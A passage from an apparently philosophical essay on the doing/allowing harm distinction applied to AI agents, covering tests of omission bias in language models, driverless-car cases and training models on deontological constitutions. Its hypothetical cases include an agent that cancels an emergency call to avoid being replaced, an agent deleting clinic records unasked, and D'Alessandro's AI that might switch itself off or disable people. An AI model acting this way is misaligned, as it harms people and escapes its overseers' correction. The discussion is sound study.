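The main test covered eight small or old models, whose rates of omission bias ran from 6% to 55%. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6, whose rates ran from 6% to 25%. In each of the three families where they compared two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. None of the 13 models belongs to the newest generation, so we can't tell from these figures how a current model would answer.

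The scenarios are also harder than most. Lee and colleagues instructed a model to answer 657 paired dilemmas according to each of five moral theories, and kept only those where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate for the original eight models was 30% on the dilemmas they kept and 17% on a random sample of all 657. For the other five models, it was 17% and 8%.

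Two "no" answers also probably don't always show a bias. Kamm describes a runaway trolley heading towards five people, with five others on a side track. A bystander could turn it, but it seems clear that she must not. If the trolley were heading for the other five, she still should not turn it. A model that answered "no" both times would give the answers most people would consider right, but the test would count it as biased. Someone who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing should expect some answers like this, because the doctrine holds that how an outcome comes about matters as well as what the outcome is. Lee and colleagues say that their rate doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better, but their way of choosing scenarios assumes that a consistent moral theory favours the same outcome whichever outcome happens by default.

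The models' answers were also about what they would do, not whether someone else had done or allowed a harm, so a model could strongly favor inaction and still classify other agents' conduct correctly. The figures are a reason to test a model before using it as a judge, and the pairs of cases show how to design the test. The friend who waits for the driver's word corresponds to the alarm in Withheld Approval, and the friend who will go ahead unless stopped corresponds to the alarm in Cancelled Alert.

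Asking a model to allow for its own bias can increase that bias. When Lee and colleagues told the original eight models to imagine the reversed default before answering, the average rate of omission bias rose from 30% to 57%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it reached 96%. The average rose to 40% when the models were told to argue against their first answer. It fell to 14% when they were told to think step by step, though part of that drop came from a shift to answering "yes" both times. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may use its reasoning to justify a cautious first answer.

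The order of the options can also matter. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 30% and 66% of three older models' choices in paired comparisons depended on which option came first. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. If "doing harm" is always listed first, a model may choose it because of its position.

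### Changing the case and asking again

Suppose someone reads the log of Cancelled Alert, treats the model alone as the agent, and decides that the model did the harm. We can check this verdict by changing the description and asking again, but we need to know beforehand which changes should affect the verdict.

The easiest change is to reword the case, for example by replacing "it cancelled the call" with "it cleared the alert from the queue". If the verdict changes, it depended on the choice of verb.

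Swapping the default, by contrast, changes the facts. If the call goes out only when the agent approves it, the case becomes Withheld Approval, and on Quinn's and McMahan's accounts the verdict should change from "did" to "allowed". Someone who applies either account and still says "did" may be responding to the death or to the agent's reasons, rather than to how the agent was related to the death. On Rickless's account, the verdict should be "allowed" in both cases.

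To remove the malice, we can keep the cancellation but suppose again that the agent cancels because five other people need the only ambulance. This is better than making the agent ignorant of the danger, which would change what it knew as well as why it acted. Quinn's verdict should stay the same, but McMahan's may properly change if the new reason means that the agent was acting for the building's owners. We can also delete the model's reasoning from the log before anyone classifies the case, so that readers see the cancelled call but not the passage about avoiding replacement.

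Another useful check is to replace the agent with a security guard who presses the same button. If the verdict changes, there may be a good reason. For example, the guard is clearly separate from the alarm, while the agent may not be. If nobody can find a good reason, the reader may just be treating software differently from people.

Each version should go to a different reader, or to a new session of the model, with the options in a different order. Otherwise readers may try to be consistent with their earlier answers, and a model may do worse because both defaults are in its context.

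These checks can expose an unstable verdict, but a verdict that passes them may still be wrong, because people can share a mistake. A closer comparison won't always settle a disagreement either. *Fifty years of killing and letting die* points out that a perfect analogy to a disputed case wouldn't help, because people would be just as divided about the analogy. Colombo thinks there may not always be a fact about where the line falls. If readers still disagree after the checks, it is better to record how they divided than to report the majority's answer.

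## What a verdict implies when the agent is a machine

Readers who disagree about whether the agent in Cancelled Alert did the harm or allowed it may still agree that it should have let the call go out. The classification matters only if doing harm requires more justification than allowing it. That seems true for Bob, who may drive past Victor but may not push the boulder at him. The philosophers who defend this difference mostly had people in mind. Some of their reasons apply to any agent that causes harm, while others seem to apply only to an agent with its own life to lead.

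### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

Foot bases the doctrine on two kinds of rights. A negative right is a right not to be interfered with, and a positive right is a right to other people's help. She thinks it generally takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects this with her account of sequences by arguing that anyone who interferes breaks into one sequence of events and starts another. Violating a negative right is therefore a way of doing harm.

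Someone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will also doubt that negative rights are stronger than positive ones. Quinn answers with an argument about what makes a person's body his own. He imagines a man trapped on a road, whom a driver could run over to reach other people in time to save them. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the driver's permission to run him over would depend only on whether the others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. The man's refusal would make no difference, and his body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn concludes that a body is someone's own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. He adds that giving positive rights priority instead would be incoherent.

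Howard-Snyder objects that rights can be divided up in many other ways. We could put children's rights ahead of adults' rights, or rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. These rules seem arbitrary and wasteful, but she thinks Quinn's argument supports them about as well as it supports his own rule.

Woollard tries to fill this gap by distinguishing two ways of imposing on someone. In causal imposition, one person's behaviour substantially affects what belongs to another, against the owner's wishes. In normative imposition, one person's needs require another to use his body or belongings to help. The constraint against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and the permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. Woollard thinks people's bodies and possessions are fully their own only if they have both protections. A laptop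 isn't really mine if other people may use it whenever they want, or if I must type out strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would harm me. Neither protection is absolute, and she thinks people must make substantial sacrifices in emergencies that involve them personally.

This is a better reply to Howard-Snyder than Quinn's, since a rule that protected only the upper half of the body would let others use everyone's legs. The reply still depends on how much ownership matters. A consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, might say that people own their bodies only in a weaker sense, because letting them decide what happens to their bodies usually has the best results.

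### Bennett's alternative explanation

Bennett denies that the distinction matters in itself, and he explains differently why killing usually seems worse than letting die. A harm was probably difficult or burdensome to avoid if most of the ways a person could have behaved would have led to it, and probably easy to avoid if only a few would have. Bringing about a harm is worse when one could easily have avoided it, so killing is usually worse. Bennett sees no moral difference when avoiding the harm is equally difficult and all else is equal.

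Push and Non-Interpose are a problem for this explanation because, in both cases, Bob would die if he spared Victor. Bennett has to say that people are wrong to judge the two cases differently.

If he is right, there is little reason to be more lenient about harms that software allows than about harms it does. In Unsent Report, the agent could have warned the landlord with one sentence in its final summary, which would have been about as easy as not sending the delete command in Deleted Records. The danger might have been hard to notice, for example if the heater appeared in one line among thousands of files, but the agent's mistake in Deleted Records could also have been hard to notice.

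### Reasons about the victim and reasons about the agent

Woollard sorts defences of the doctrine by whom they focus on. Foot's and Quinn's focus on the victim, because they start from the victim's rights. Scheffler's focuses on the agent. He argues that accepting any moral requirement means taking on the task of regulating one's own conduct, so anyone who accepts one already gives special importance to what they themselves do. Woollard's own defence focuses on both the victim and the agent.

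Kamm's account also has both elements. She asks whether the victim loses only what the agent's help would have given him, and she thinks it matters that saving him would impose on the agent.

In 2020 Kamm asked whether such reasons still apply when the agent is a machine. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so the reasons about the victim arguably apply to both in the same way. But reasons that depend on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experiences.

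If Kamm is right, software could be subject to the constraint against doing harm without having the permission to allow harm. The man in Cancelled Alert has the same claim to his life whether a colleague or a program cancels the call. But a program without experiences has no life that a duty to rescue him could disrupt. Scheffler's argument would apply only to software that can accept a requirement and answer for breaking it, which Keshet thinks no language model can do.

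### Hospital Driverless Car

Woollard develops this idea for driverless cars. In Hospital Driverless Car, a car is taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Nyholm (2023) points out in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Kamm had already imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its makers had to program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if this meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

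Woollard thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to. One person dies either way, so the number of deaths doesn't explain this. The simplest explanation is that continuing would be doing harm, and that the pedestrian has a claim against it. The car would do harm just by carrying on, much like the train in Rescue III.

Lightning can kill a pedestrian without violating any constraint against doing harm, and a driverless car isn't quite like either lightning or a human driver. Woollard thinks that if people adopted a convention of treating the car as an agent, the constraint would really apply to it, even if the car isn't actually an agent.

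Woollard doesn't think we could extend the constraint against doing harm to everything that causes harm. A claim against a rain cloud would be meaningless, and a claim that other people must protect me from rain clouds would give me authority over their bodies. Extending the constraint to driverless cars has neither problem. Woollard's shorter piece, *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, concludes that there must be some constraint against driverless cars doing harm, although its precise form is unsettled.

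### Keeling's motorcyclist

Woollard discusses the permission to allow harm using a case from Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car, which Woollard assumes is empty, can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but save them. Keeling says it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene.

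Woollard asks for whom a requirement to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. Even if the killing is permissible, which she leaves open, it would be too much to require of a human driver, but an empty car makes no sacrifice. Its programmers have to decide how it should respond to such crashes anyway, and programming it to intervene need not be harder than programming it not to. The requirement might be too demanding for them if they risked prosecution for an unjust killing, or if they couldn't program the intervention without causing unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Otherwise, Woollard thinks it would be reasonable to allow driverless cars on the road only if they minimise traffic deaths whenever possible.

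Even if the car has rights of its own, they may not include a right not to help. Christian List argues that machines can have moral and legal rights, as a university can, but only derivative ones. He thinks machines are not conscious and so don't matter for their own sake, which means they have only the rights that serve the interests of beings who do. Woollard finds this highly plausible, and she can't see whose interests it would serve to give an empty car a right not to help.

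List also thinks engineers could design driverless cars that make moral judgments and are morally responsible for what they do. Such a car could have a person's duties without the permissions that limit them.

The case changes if the car has a passenger and can prevent a crash only by putting itself in the way. It seems too demanding to require the passenger to sacrifice herself, but here the car would carry her into danger without her having to do anything. Woollard concludes that the passenger is now protected by a constraint against harming her in a particular way, rather than by a permission to refuse help. For cars, the distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore takes on part of the Doctrine of Double Effect, which separates intended harm from merely foreseen harm.

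Woollard thinks that when existing concepts leave such questions open and conventions have to settle them, people may be negotiating new moral distinctions rather than discovering how the old ones apply.

### Machines as natural disasters

Woollard describes a very different view, held by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves. They imagine a scale from intentional human acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, and they place autonomous machines near the earthquakes. They argue that an agent must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason. Acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, and those require conscious experience, which machines lack, at least for now.

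If machines aren't agents, nobody can blame or praise them, but what they cause can still be good or bad. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves conclude that it would be best if machines acted as consequentialists, always producing the best outcome. On this view, whether a machine does harm or allows it makes no moral difference in itself.

It doesn't follow that people may build such machines. Someone who designs and releases a machine that will kill a woman seems to act about as wrongly as someone who kills her himself. But Talbot, Jenkins and Purves also argue that people may build a consequentialist machine under certain kinds of uncertainty, even if consequentialism is false.

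List rejects the step from beliefs to consciousness. He thinks a driverless car can have beliefs and act on them, as a company can. Hospital Driverless Car is also a problem for Talbot, Jenkins and Purves. A consequentialist car with two dying passengers would run over the pedestrian to save them. The three could reply that the pedestrian's complaint is against the people who built the car, which seems fair if somebody deliberately programmed it to drive on. But Woollard says it isn't clear whether they would say the same about someone who merely failed to program a machine not to violate rights. Deleted Records is closer to this second case, because nobody told the agent to delete the clinic's appointments.

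### From cars to software agents

The pedestrian's claim carries over most easily from cars to software agents. A patient whose treatment depends on an appointment has the same claim whether a clerk or a coding agent deletes the appointment. If the agent did the harm, the deletion needed as strong a justification as a clerk's would have.

Woollard's treatment of the empty car also applies here, and it makes "it only allowed the harm" a weak defence for software. A duty to mention the heater would not have given anyone the use of the agent's body or interrupted any plans of its own. The reasons for limiting such a duty are its effects on people. An agent that reported every suspected hazard might send the landlord so many warnings that he stopped reading them, or reveal things that tenants had a right to keep private. It would also use computing that somebody has to pay for.

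Software agents can control equipment that people depend on. Suppose an agent runs the drug pumps on a hospital ward. If it gave one patient a dangerously large dose of sedative, the only nurse would be free to save five others. Like the car's passenger, that patient isn't being asked to make a sacrifice, so a permission to refuse help would not protect her. She needs a constraint against the overdose.

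Conventions are harder to carry over to AI agents. A car is a single object that needs official permission to use public roads, so the authorities can decide at that point what it must do and who is responsible for it. But a landlord can often set an AI agent to work on his files without asking anyone's permission. A convention for such agents would also need a definition of "the agent", which could mean one session, the model, or the model together with its tools.

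### The paralysis argument

The doctrine would be hard to accept if it also ruled out nearly everything people ordinarily do. MacAskill and Mogensen argue in *The paralysis argument* (2019) that standard versions do this once we consider the long-run effects of everyday behaviour.

Suppose a man drives to the shops and delays a few other drivers. The delay slightly changes when some of them conceive children, so different children are born. Those children will suffer and cause harm, and so will their descendants. The man can't foresee the details, but he can expect his trip to lead to a great many harms and benefits.

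Suppose a man expects a trip to lead to 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of benefit, and the reasons against doing harm weigh twice as much as the reasons to provide an equal benefit. The trip then scores 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000. If he stays in bed, different people will be born, with about as many harms and benefits in their lives, but he will merely have allowed the harms. If allowed harms count only once, staying in bed scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. He should therefore stay in bed, and by the same reasoning do as little as possible for the rest of his life. An AI agent that followed this reasoning would have to leave every request unanswered.

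The published version of *The Paralysis Argument* contends that unforeseeable consequences, more often raised as an objection to consequentialism, are an even greater problem for its opponents. MacAskill and Mogensen think the argument's conclusion is absurd. The response they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term.

Unruh offers a less drastic solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if it increases somebody's *ex ante* risk, meaning the risk they face before anyone knows how things will turn out. The trip to the shops may lead to a murder in two hundred years, but beforehand it doesn't make anyone more likely to be murdered. Pushing a boulder towards Victor does increase his risk.

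This seems a good reply, and it would let an AI agent answer ordinary email without considering its effects on distant generations. But it wouldn't protect a firm that gives a coding agent access to a clinic's live database, knowing that such agents sometimes change the wrong records. Giving the agent access increases the patients' risk beforehand, even if nobody can say which of them will miss treatment.

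### Could moral rules make an AI dangerous?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, accepts Unruh's reply but uses related arguments against the idea that an AI with good moral rules would be safe. He calls an AI morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide its behaviour to a large degree, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. They look like a promising source of rules because many of these theories strongly discourage harm.

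D'Alessandro's main worry comes from the principle that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons to provide a benefit of the same size. Anyone who creates a person causes that person's pains as well as pleasures. If a harmful act is permissible only when its benefits are far greater than its harms, and the expected benefits of an ordinary life aren't that much greater, it is wrong to have children. The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion, but he relies on the stronger claim that most human lives are very bad.

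An AI that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help create new people, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro describes two more dangerous possibilities. The AI might expect people to use it later to help create enormous numbers of beings, for example by colonising the galaxy. If its rule were to minimise the wrongs it would ever commit, it might prefer to disable about 10¹⁰ people now rather than help create 10²³ or more later. An AI that refused to harm anyone might still want people to act rightly, and might persuade them to stop having children.

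D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing a death, so if a rule such as "never kill people" banned every act with that risk, the AI could do almost nothing. The designers could instead permit any act that is safe with a probability above some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary. The rule also wouldn't rank one forbidden act as worse than another, even if the first would cause human extinction and the second a thousand deaths.

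D'Alessandro thinks moral rules may still work well in some contexts, but that safety should come first when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, partly because extinction can't be undone.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm plays only a small part in this argument. The conclusion about children depends on how harms compare with benefits. The AI that disables people also treats the constraint as a goal, since it acts to reduce the number of its own future violations. Some philosophers defend this view of constraints, but it fits poorly with Quinn's and Woollard's reasons. The people whom the AI would disable have a say over their own bodies, and that say shouldn't count for less because the AI expects to do something worse later. The argument therefore works better as a warning about how to state the rule than as an objection to the distinction.

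### A model trained on the rule

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a language model on answers written to fit a constitution of ten deontological principles. Article VI states the doctrine that doing harm "is morally weightier than allowing harm to occur". They compared this constitution with three others, based on consequentialism, virtue ethics, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to human beings.

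Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. A larger model then criticised and rewrote its answers to harmful requests using one of the constitutions, and the researchers trained the small model on the rewritten answers. Each training set had 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" sets, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" sets.

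More than 90% of the helpful-only model's answers on the safety tests were unsafe. All four constitutions lowered this rate considerably, and even the least successful narrow training reduced harmful answers by about 56 percentage points. After broad training, the virtue-ethics model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe, with no significant difference between the deontological and consequentialist models. The order changed after narrow training. For instance, the consequentialist model was the safest when the safety examples were only about harassment.

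Del Pinal and colleagues also gave the models 360 items asking whether they would make various moral statements. The deontological models agreed with many statements about duties and moral rules, and they agreed with utilitarian statements less than the other models did. On a rough measure of how well a model matched its own constitution, the deontological model scored 6 out of 8 after broad training and 8 out of 8 after narrow training.

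These results are for whole constitutions, so we can't tell from them what Article VI contributed. The safety tests also consist mostly of requests for help with something harmful, and Del Pinal and colleagues note that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same kind of response to such requests. For example, a model can refuse to help someone ruin a colleague's reputation whether or not it distinguishes between doing and allowing harm.

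Even a model that followed Article VI exactly could not use it to classify Cancelled Alert. The article mentions enabling as a further distinction but doesn't specify whether removing a safeguard counts as doing or allowing harm. Another article strictly forbids intentional harm to innocent people, which would probably rule out cancelling the call to avoid being replaced, however we classify it. A third forbids violating a constraint to prevent violations by others. It doesn't cover violating a constraint to prevent one's own future violations, the possibility that worries D'Alessandro, so the bans on murder and coercion would have to rule that out.

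To find out what the rule does, researchers could train two models on constitutions that are identical except that only one includes Article VI, then give both models Cancelled Alert and Withheld Approval. If the article worked as intended, the model trained with it would require a stronger reason to cancel a call than to withhold approval, and the difference would be larger than in the other model. Woollard's argument about the empty car suggests also testing whether the model trained with the article became too ready to let people die when it could save them without sacrificing anything.
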